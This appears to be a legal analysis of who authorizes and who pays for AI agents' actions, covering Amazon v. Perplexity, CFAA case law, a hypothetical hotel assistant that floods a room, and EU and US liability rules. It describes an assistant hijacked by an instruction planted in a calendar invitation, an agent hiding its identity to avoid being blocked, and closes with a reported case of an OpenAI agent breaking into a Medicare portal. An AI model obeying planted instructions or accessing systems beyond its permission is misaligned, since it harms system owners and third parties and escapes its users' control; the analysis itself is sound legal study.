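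The court held Power liable for continuing after the letter. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quotes the court's central point that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a person carrying a shotgun even if a customer has lent that person the key to a safe deposit box. By the same reasoning, a guest's permission would not protect an assistant's company after the hotel had told the company to stay out.

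The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is more helpful to users. A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his department let him use, but not for private purposes. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The test was whether he could enter the system and the relevant area within it. He could, and the department's rule about the purpose of a search did not change that. The Court warned that the opposite reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

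A hotel rule that guests must not use software to change the temperature resembles the police department's policy in Van Buren v. United States, because the guest has a valid login and the rule only limits how the guest may use it. But the Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies can make access unauthorised, or whether only technical barriers can. The sergeant also ran the search himself, so the case does not settle whose permission counts when a company's software acts for someone.

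### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's instructions. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterwards.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet gave Amazon's customers worse service, for instance by not letting them add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk and of hiding the agent. Browsers normally send websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to send a string revealing that an agent was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the agent.

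Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over its "agentic" shopping tool. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity replied in a post, quoted by Payments Dive, that Amazon did not believe in "your right to hire labor".

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the whole case. She had earlier indicated that the decision was a close call. Following *Power Ventures*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet towards the $5,000 loss. Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on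 Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal, so the ban never took practical effect.

Three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA. Smith reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is neither because it is a tool. The judges concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

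The judges therefore never decided whether Amazon's refusal had removed Perplexity's authorization. They left *Power Ventures* standing and noted that the court in that case had simply assumed access. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. Amazon's claim under California's computer access law failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

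### Why the user's browser mattered

The decision depends on the route by which the Assistant's requests reached Amazon:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page to that computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
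5. The browser on the user's computer makes the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't choose where to click, whereas Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Amazon's objection has some merit, because a user may type one sentence and leave dozens of decisions to those servers.

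The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk. Many agents work this way. Wu gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, announced in July 2025, which runs on its own virtual computer. Two assistants could therefore buy the same kettle for the same customer, but only one of their developers might be liable for hacking.

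The ruling also gives companies an incentive to avoid identifying their agents. Perplexity was protected because its agent worked through the customer's own browser and account without identifying itself, which is close to the impersonation that security specialists advise against. A company that openly connects its servers to the owner's could be easier to sue.

### What the court left open

Smith wrote that the judges were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence), whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering a website, or which costs count as loss. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

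That footnote points Amazon towards its own customers. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if they are the ones who access Amazon's computers. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents in breach of those terms. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. Retailers would lose sales by banning their own shoppers, which gives them a reason to sue a rival instead.

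Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises the association's objection that companies could no longer tell when they are responsible for what their agents do. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

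Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that the complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling covers only the facts then before the judges, so new evidence about how the Assistant works could reopen the question of access.

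Amazon also showed that an owner can refuse an agent without going to court. It asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, a new AI assistant, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and shoppers saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, says Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods.

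### The owner's veto

Amazon wants the owner to decide. In its statement about Comet, it compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its request for a rehearing also made a security argument, and MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes a passage about "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems.

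The delivery comparison is weaker than it looks, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food through its own service, while the Assistant shops using an account that Amazon gave the customer. A closer comparison is a shopper who sends a relative to the shop with a list.

The main objection to a veto is that an owner could use it without a good reason. A retailer could admit its own agent and ban every competitor's. Wu points out that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites, so those retailers could block the feature under Amazon's own rule. If access after a refusal also violated the CFAA, a private company could make ordinary shopping a federal crime by objecting to the shopper's software.

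Owners can reply that they cannot inspect every assistant and that they suffer when one misbehaves. Goldman agrees that owners need some power to repel hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need. A veto is therefore easier to justify for the door of room 412 than for its heating.

### The user's permission carried over

Under the opposite rule, anyone allowed to use a system may choose the software they use it with. Pattison and colleagues defend this rule on policy grounds, with exceptions for concrete harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity with a narrower technical argument that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant.

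In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit similarly held that a person who is generally allowed to take files does not violate California's computer access law by using a forbidden method to take them. Rimini, a support company, had used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for Oracle's own customers, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method.

Users can't consent to risks that fall on other people. A guest may accept that an assistant will sometimes make the room too warm, but can't accept on behalf of everyone in the building that it will flood the hotel's server with requests or open the wrong door. Similarly, *Power Ventures* required permission from both the users and Facebook, because the messages concerned the users' data but used Facebook's machines.

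Defenders of the user can answer that the owner should restrict dangerous behaviour, not a type of software. The hotel could cap the number of commands per minute for everyone and require the guest to confirm any request to open a door. That is a good answer, but some of these limits work only if the hotel can tell when software is acting. Perplexity's failure to identify its agent is therefore the weakest part of its case. But developers have little reason to make their agents identify themselves if owners block every agent that does. A fair rule would have to both require agents to identify themselves and forbid owners from refusing them just for being agents.

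### Whose errand the agent was running

Wu proposes that courts presume a company shares its user's authorization while its agent carries out the user's task, wherever the agent's servers are. The owner could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the company's own ends.

Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent's authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834, the court held that an employer is liable for a servant's driving on the employer's business but not on "a frolic of his own".

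An assistant that reads the temperature in room 412 before setting the heating to 21 °C is acting for the guest. If its maker also used guests' logins to record how the heating behaved in hundreds of hotels, and sold the results to a thermostat company, the maker would be acting for itself and would need the hotels' permission.

The hotel can't see what the guest asked for, so it may be unable to tell whether the assistant is acting for the guest or for the company that made it. Wu replies that the assistant's requests reach the owner's servers, where the owner can examine them, and that a court can make the company disclose the rest. Disclosure may help a judge months later, but the hotel has to accept or refuse a thermostat command when it arrives. An assistant may also serve both the guest and the company, for example by booking the guest a better room that earns the company a commission.

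Wu's test also does not account for prompt injection. If a planted invitation gets the assistant to open the door of room 412, the assistant is acting for a stranger rather than for the guest or the company that made it. Wu's presumption gives way only when the company pursues its own ends, so the assistant's access would apparently remain authorised. The agency law behind the test suggests the opposite, because the guest did not want to let a stranger in. The test would need an exception for hijacked agents before a court applied it to locks.

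Even so, it is a better test for hacking than the location of a server, because it depends on something users and owners care about. It works less well for deciding whether an owner may block an agent.

### From websites to thermostats and locks

The CFAA could apply to a hotel thermostat, since a connected thermostat processes data and a hotel serves travellers from other states. If an assistant operates the hotel's app on the guest's phone, the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that the guest is the one who enters the hotel's system.

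If the assistant's company contacts the hotel's server directly, as some of the OAuth arrangements would have it do, the company looks more like the one accessing the server. But under those arrangements the hotel's server issues a token for the assistant, which is good evidence of the hotel's permission. If the hotel later cancels the token and tells the company to stop, *Power Ventures* suggests that the company must comply. A token therefore gives both sides a clearer legal position than a shared password does.

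The $5,000 threshold would stop most hotels from suing over a guest's heating. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1.5-kilowatt heater that never switched off would cost $7.20 a day to run and take almost two years to reach $5,000. The heating bill may not count at all, because the Act defines loss mainly as costs such as those of investigating a breach and restoring a system. Amazon used its own engineers to investigate, and a hotel that hired engineers to do the same could reach the threshold much sooner.

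An employee who connects an assistant the employer has forbidden to a system they are allowed to use is probably not committing a federal crime. Wu cites a 2025 decision in which another appeals court declined to extend the CFAA to breaches of workplace computer policies. The employer can still discipline the employee. A city has a stronger case against a resident whose assistant breaks into a traffic signal controller, because the city never gave the resident access to pass on to the assistant.

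### Trespass to chattels

Owners may also sue for trespass to chattels, an older tort that covers interference with someone else's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers. The owner generally has to show that the interference damaged the property or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time.

Two disputes in California turned on whether the unwanted use harmed, or threatened to harm, the owner's computers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge barred a company from searching eBay's auctions with software that visited the site about 100,000 times a day. The judge worried that other companies would do the same and that together they would slow eBay's system. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had emailed criticism of Intel to thousands of its staff. The messages annoyed the company but did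 not damage its computers or stop them working.

An assistant that sets room 412 to 21 °C is more like the emails than the searches, because the thermostat is doing what the hotel installed it to do. A battery-powered lock is more vulnerable. If its battery could handle 30,000 requests and a faulty assistant checked once a second whether the door was shut, the battery would be flat in a little over eight hours and the hotel would lose the use of its lock. The tort also has limits that don't affect website owners. For example, a thermostat screwed to the wall may legally be part of the building, in which case other rules apply.

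*Amazon v. Perplexity* does not settle whether the guest or the assistant's maker would be trespassing, because the judges limited their answer to computer access laws. Liability for the damage is a separate question.

### The terms of the stay

A contract is usually the simplest way for a hotel to refuse assistants. The contract could allow guests to change the temperature only with the dial or by using the hotel's app themselves. If a guest broke that rule, the hotel could close the guest's app account or, in a serious case, end the stay.

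The owner's terms bind the guest only if they are part of the booking contract, and they generally do not bind the assistant's maker, which never agreed to them. In *Olley v. Marlborough Court* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that a notice on a hotel bedroom wall disclaiming responsibility for stolen belongings was not part of the contract, because the guests had already contracted at the reception desk. A "no AI assistants" card beside the thermostat would face the same objection.

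The terms also can't override a guest's disability rights, so a US hotel might have to allow an assistant, or provide another control, for someone who can't turn the dial.

Goldman warns that if every website and building uses contracts to set its own rules about software, people will break some of them without knowing. A guest who stays at thirty hotels a year is unlikely to read each hotel's policy on assistants, but the assistant could if hotels published their policies in a form it could process.

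### Data rights under the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products rights against the companies that hold the products' data. It defines a user as someone who owns the product, has temporary rights to use it under a contract, or receives a related service.

The definition does not mention hotel guests. A guest has paid for a room and may use what is in it, which resembles the rental agreements that the Act's preamble gives as an example. But the contract is for accommodation, and the hotel keeps control of the thermostat. A tenant who rents a flat with a connected thermostat for a year fits the definition much better. The guest's best argument may be that controlling the heating through the hotel's app counts as receiving a related service, a term that includes software that a product needs for one of its functions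 or that someone connects later to add a function. A short-term guest could qualify, but the text leaves room for a hotel to disagree.

A guest who counted as a user would gain rights to data, but those rights would not let the assistant change the temperature. Article 4 lets a user obtain data that the product generates, and Article 5 lets the user have it sent to another company. The guest could therefore ask for the temperature readings from their stay, or have them sent to the assistant's maker. Neither article requires anyone to obey a command, so a hotel could hand over a reading of 19 °C and still refuse a request for 22 °C.

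The Article 5 right to send data elsewhere does not cover transfers to companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, including Google's parent, Alphabet. A guest who used Google's Gemini could request the readings but could not use Article 5 to have them sent to Google.

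## Who pays when the command causes harm

If a command from a guest's assistant does damage, somebody has to pay for it, whether or not the hotel has to accept the assistant. Suppose the hotel also lets guests open a motorised window through its app, and the guest in room 412 has passed that permission to the assistant. The hotel's rule is that no window should open when the wind is above 60 km/h. At 21:14 on 6 December, while the guest is in the hotel bar and a storm is blowing, the assistant sends the command and the window opens. Rain comes in at 2 litres a minute for two hours and runs through the floor into room 312. The hotel spends $8,000 repairing the ceiling and carpet there, and the guest in 312 loses a laptop and clothes worth $2,000.

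The guest in 312 did nothing wrong and might sue any of four parties. The strength of each claim depends on why the window opened. Courts have decided few cases like this, so these ratings are predictions:

| Why the window opened | Guest in 412 | Assistant's provider | Hotel | Device maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guest ordered it | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| The assistant misread the guest | Weak | Fairly strong | Moderate | Weak |
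| A stranger planted the instruction | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| The hotel's system ignored its wind limit | Weak to moderate | Weak | Strong | Strong if its product was at fault |

The hotel is both a possible defendant and a victim, and any fault of its own would reduce what it could recover for the ceiling.

### The guest ordered it

Suppose the guest, who can hear the storm from the bar, tells the assistant, "My room's stuffy, open the window." In US agency law, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not agents. A court would therefore apply the idea by analogy, but the answer here is easy because the assistant did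 what the guest asked.

The upstairs guest authorised the assistant's command, but that alone does not make them liable for the water damage. The guest in 312 would have to prove negligence, which means that someone owed a duty to take care, failed to take it and thereby caused the damage. Opening a window above somebody else's room in a storm and staying in the bar is probably careless, whether the guest opens it by hand or through an assistant. The assistant's provider has a good defence because its product did what the guest asked, though an assistant that had already read a storm warning should arguably have mentioned it.

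The hotel is exposed because it fitted motors to its windows and made a rule about wind but none about rain. American judges sometimes apply a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P the probability of the accident without it and L the resulting loss. If the hotel could expect one such flood every five years, P × L would be 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,000 a year. A rain sensor that prevented the floods for $500 a year would easily be worth having.

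Suppose a court put 70% of the blame on the guest and 30% on the hotel. The hotel could recover 70% of its own loss, or $5,600. In some places, the guest in 312 could recover the whole $2,000 from either the hotel or the other guest, but in others only $1,400 from the other guest and $600 from the hotel. In England, the guest in 312 might get a small sum without proving fault, because the Hotel Proprietors Act 1956 preserves an old rule that innkeepers are liable for damage to guests' belongings. A hotel that displays the proper notice can limit this liability to £50 an item and £100 in total, unless the hotel or its staff were to blame.

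### The assistant misread the guest

Suppose the guest said, "I'd like some fresh air once the storm has passed," and the assistant opened the window at once. The assistant had no actual authority to open it at 21:14, because the request could not reasonably be read as permission to do so during the storm. If the guest had said only "let some air in", a reasonable listener might have opened the window, so the assistant would have had authority to do the same even if the guest had meant the fan.

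The assistant probably had apparent authority, which exists when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The guest approved window control on the hotel's consent page, and the hotel knew nothing about the later conversation. If the hotel charged a fee for the command, the guest would probably owe it. But apparent authority does not make the guest careless. The guest in 312 never relied on the assistant's authority and gains little from proving it.

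The guest in 312 has a better claim against the provider, and could argue that it was negligent in testing the assistant or in letting it operate windows without confirmation. The claim would be strong if the provider's own tests had shown that the assistant misread timing conditions in one request out of 50. Without such evidence, a single mistake doesn't prove carelessness, since careful companies also ship imperfect software.

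Under US product liability law, a claimant can also try to show that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Courts have traditionally applied this law to physical goods. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, without finding the developer liable.

Contract terms may move the loss to the person least to blame, in this case a guest whose instruction was perfectly clear. Hotels often require guests to pay for damage. If this hotel's terms extend that to damage by "any software the guest connects", it can charge the $8,000 the next morning to the card it has on file. The guest could then turn to the provider, but the provider's terms might limit its liability to a year's subscription. At $20 a month, that would be $240, and the guest would lose the other $7,760.

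Under UK and EU consumer law, courts can set aside unfair terms, and both of these terms look vulnerable. US courts enforce such limits more often. Neither contract binds the guest in 312, who can sue the provider for the full $2,000. For a sum this small, though, the hotel's insurer would probably pay for the ceiling and decide that suing an AI company wasn't worth the trouble.

### A stranger planted the instruction

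If the command came from text hidden in a calendar invitation, the stranger who wrote it is liable for deliberate damage, but that is little use if nobody can find the stranger. The guest in 412 has a good defence unless they ignored a specific warning or turned off a confirmation step, because reading one's calendar through an assistant is ordinary.

The provider can't always avoid liability by blaming a criminal if guarding against criminals was part of its job. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took a bracelet, and the decorator had to pay for it because the householder could expect him to keep thieves out. Developers have known about planted instructions for years, so a provider that let instructions in unread emails operate a window without any check would be in a similar position.

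A provider that had taken sensible precautions would be harder to hold liable, because no known defence stops every planted instruction and negligence law does not require the impossible. The claimant's best argument would be that the provider omitted a simple precaution, such as prompting the guest before any window opened in the rain.

The hotel received a valid token and could not see the invitation, so it can fairly deny responsibility for the deception. It is still responsible for the missing rain sensor, which would have kept the window shut no matter who wrote the instruction.

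### The hotel's system ignored its own limit

In the last version, the system opens the window despite an 80 km/h wind. The guest in 312 has a strong claim against the hotel, whoever sent the command, because the hotel had recognised the danger and failed to enforce its own rule. A guest who asked for an open window can argue that the app normally refuses dangerous requests. That argument is reasonable, but less convincing because the guest could hear the wind.

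The loss may then move from the hotel to a supplier. The hotel would still bear the loss if its technician had typed 600 instead of 60. But if the window's software discarded the limit after a restart, the hotel could claim against the seller for breach of contract, and the guest in 312 could sue the maker for a defective product. Sellers often exclude or cap their liability for business losses, so the hotel might recover less from the seller than it paid out. The maker could also be liable if it knew about the fault and didn't tell its customers.

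The assistant's provider has a good defense here, because programs routinely send requests that another system may refuse. Its defense would be weaker if the assistant had read the wind speed, been refused, and kept trying until the system made a mistake.

### The crane driver in Liverpool

In the window case, one company supplies the assistant, someone else directs it, and a third party's machine carries out its commands. Courts met a similar arrangement when one firm lent a worker to another. An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong its employee commits at work, which means it pays even if it was not itself at fault. When the worker is on loan, it is hard to decide which firm counts as the employer.

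In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins and Griffith* (1947), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver, Newall, to a firm loading a ship in Liverpool. The board paid Newall and could dismiss him, while the hirers told him which cargo to move. Newall drove the crane carelessly and injured a man who worked for neither of them. Under the hire terms, drivers were the hirers' servants, but the House of Lords held the board liable. Lord Porter's main test was who could tell the driver how to do the work. The hirers could tell Newall what to lift but not how to handle the controls, and Newall had testified that he took orders from nobody. The judges also held that a worker's regular employer has a heavy burden to meet to shift liability to the hirer.

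By analogy, the guest decides what the assistant should do, while the provider, through training and software, determines how it understands a sentence and when it asks for confirmation. If the guest said "once the storm has passed" and the assistant opened the window immediately, the mistake was in how it did the work, which under *Mersey Docks* would be a reason to make the provider pay. Under the same case, a term in the provider's contract stating that the assistant "acts solely for the user" would have limited effect, since the guest in 312 never agreed to it. Such a term can still settle who pays in the end. In *Arthur White v. Tarmac* (1967), the hirer of an excavator had to repay its owner for an injury the lent driver had caused, because the hire contract required it.

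In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's act, although judges had long assumed that only one employer could be liable. A fitter's mate, supplied by one company to work for the other, crawled through a duct in a factory and broke part of the sprinkler system, causing a flood. Each company had a man nearby who could have stopped him. The court divided the cost equally between the companies.

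The UK Supreme Court approved shared liability in *Various Claimants v. Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), a case about abuse by teachers at a school. Lord Phillips observed that control now usually means directing what an employee does, because employers often can't direct how a skilled person does it. That weakens the argument from *Mersey Docks* a little, since the guest decides what the assistant should do. But the judges also considered whose activity the worker was part of and who had created the risk, and both factors fit a company selling assistants better than a guest who subscribes to one.

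The analogy with workers fails partly because an employer is vicariously liable only when its employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. Newall owed the injured man a duty of care and breached it, but an assistant has no legal duties, so its provider cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. A court could instead ask whether a careful human would have opened the window, but this would be a new rule, and a human may be a poor standard for software that fails in unusual ways.

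An assistant's provider also has more control than a crane company has over its drivers, because it can change every copy of the assistant with one update. The same mistake might open windows in 500 hotels during one storm, and only the provider can correct it everywhere. This is a reason for the provider to bear more of the cost. The man who hired a crane could also watch the driver and shout, whereas the guest in the bar might not know that the assistant had done anything.

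A subscriber isn't much like an employer either. English law doesn't usually make customers vicariously liable for independent businesses, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020) that this limit still applies. The lent-worker cases therefore give little support for making the guest pay. They are most useful for dividing a loss between companies, such as the assistant's provider and the supplier of its energy-saving agent.

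### Treating an automated act as a person's act

Commercial law has dealt with automated acts for longer than accident law has. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14 allows programs to form a contract with each other even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked.

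Suppose the hotel's system in room 412 answers the window command with an offer: "Rain detected. Open only if the guest accepts liability for all water damage." The assistant accepts within a second. Under section 14, the guest cannot escape the agreement just because no human read the offer. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, under which a court might refuse to enforce one this harsh.

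The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law in 2024, addresses unexpected actions by automated systems more directly. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed using the procedure they agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on the action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

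The guest would have a good case under that rule. Few people expect an assistant to accept unlimited liability to air a room, and a hotel that offers software those terms at night should know that. The guest would have a weaker case against a disclosed $2 fee for opening the window. Neither text determines who was negligent, so neither helps the guest in 312, who has no contract with the assistant's user or provider.

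Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply to the provider, to the guest as a user, and to the hotel if its own system used AI. A British Columbia tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when it understood Air Canada to be arguing that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

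AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The guest in 312 would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the provider could still argue that it could not have foreseen the accident, that something else caused it or that the hotel was partly to blame. The provider could therefore still argue in its defence that a stranger deceived its assistant, but not that the assistant made the decision itself.

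### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, someone who sues over a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Directive 2024/2853 updates that rule and expressly includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

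The storm on 6 December comes too early for the new rules to apply. Even if it struck a hotel in Dublin a year later, the window motor would probably be old enough to fall under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. The new rules would cover an assistant released in 2027, and might cover an older one that an update had substantially changed.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has paid such a person may take over the claim. Several kinds of damage are excluded as well. If a defective assistant had opened the window, the losses would divide like this:

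| Loss | Who suffers it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and carpet of room 312 | Hotel company | No |
| Lost bookings while room 312 is closed | Hotel company | No |
| Clothes, and a laptop for both work and home | Guest in 312 | Yes |
| A laptop used only for work | Guest in 312 | No |
| Cost of recovering family photographs | Guest in 312 | Yes |
| Cost of recovering a client's files | Guest in 312 | No |
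| A wrist broken on the wet floor | Guest in 312 | Yes |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the damage in the window case, and the hotel would have to claim in negligence or under its contracts. If the room below had been a flat whose owner lived there, the directive would have covered the ceiling too.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. An assistant that ignores "once the storm has passed" would probably fail that test. The planted invitation is a harder case, because a court would have to decide how much resistance to such attacks people are entitled to expect when no product resists all of them. If the court found a defect, the stranger's part in the accident would not reduce what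 the provider owed the guest in 312.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume whichever the claimant shows is likely. Companies can challenge these presumptions. They can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, or avoid liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold if a later update under their control made it defective.

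A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the European Parliament member Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. The hotel's claim for its ceiling is one example, because the hotel must still prove fault under national law without the new presumptions.

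### Draft rules in the United States

In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House favours lawsuits over new regulations as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act outside their instructions. Members of Congress have proposed several rules to fill the gap, but none has become law.

The most ambitious proposal is in the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House of Representatives released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

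The guest in 312 is a third party, so the rule might cover a window that opened because the assistant misread its user. It would fit badly if the guest in 412 had ordered the window open, because the action would then be intended. The planted invitation is a harder case because the stranger intended the command but neither the developer nor the guest did, so liability would depend on whose intention counted. The draft also targets developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, but the company that sells the assistant may only rent such a model, and a mistake in the company's own software could cause the flood.

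*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California could presumably keep AB 316.

Other proposals divide the cost differently. Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that under this bill a deployer, here the assistant's provider, might be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then recover the developer's share. That would help the guest in 312 if the model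 came from a foreign company with no assets in the country.

### What logs and delegation records can prove

All these rules depend on knowing which of the four causes opened the window, and each party holds only part of the evidence.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel's consent record and token | The guest let this assistant open the window | What the guest wanted that evening |
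| Hotel's command log | The request at 21:14, the wind speed and the system's answer | Why the assistant sent the request |
| Provider's conversation log | The guest's words, the invitation and the model's version | Which text led to the command |
| Window's own log | When the motor moved and how far | Whether anyone had authorised it |

If the hotel's log records a wind speed of 80 km/h and an accepted command, that is enough to identify a breach of the wind limit, and the hotel or its supplier has to explain it. The log isn't enough to tell the other three causes apart, because the same valid command would arrive in each case.

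Delegation records are the best evidence of authority. A token limited to the thermostat would prove that the assistant had no permission to open a window and that the hotel's system should have refused. But even a signed delegation doesn't prove that the guest understood what it allowed.

Companies can make later changes detectable by linking each entry in a log to the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n),

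where H is a hash function and hₙ is a short fingerprint of everything up to entry n. If somebody changed the wind speed from 80 to 50 afterwards, that fingerprint and every later one would no longer match. The company could recompute them all, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. Even then, the method shows only that nobody changed the entry after that point. A broken sensor could have recorded the wrong wind speed from the start, and the software could have left out an event altogether.

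The provider's log contains the most useful evidence about intent, but the assistant's own explanation deserves little weight, because a language model asked why it opened the window will give a plausible answer whether or not it is true. The provider could learn more by giving the same model that evening's messages 200 times with the invitation and 200 times without it. If the model opened the window in 130 runs with the invitation and two without it, the invitation was very probably the cause. This works only if the provider has kept that version of the model and everything it read, and providers replace models often.

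A detailed record of the guest's conversations and email is also a privacy risk, and on most evenings there is no damage to investigate. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs for a few weeks and preserve the relevant part as soon as anyone reports damage, though this works only if someone reports it before the logs are deleted.

### The Medicare portal and notice to the owner

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal's owner learned of it almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into the portal after it failed to get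 non-public data from one Australian agency.

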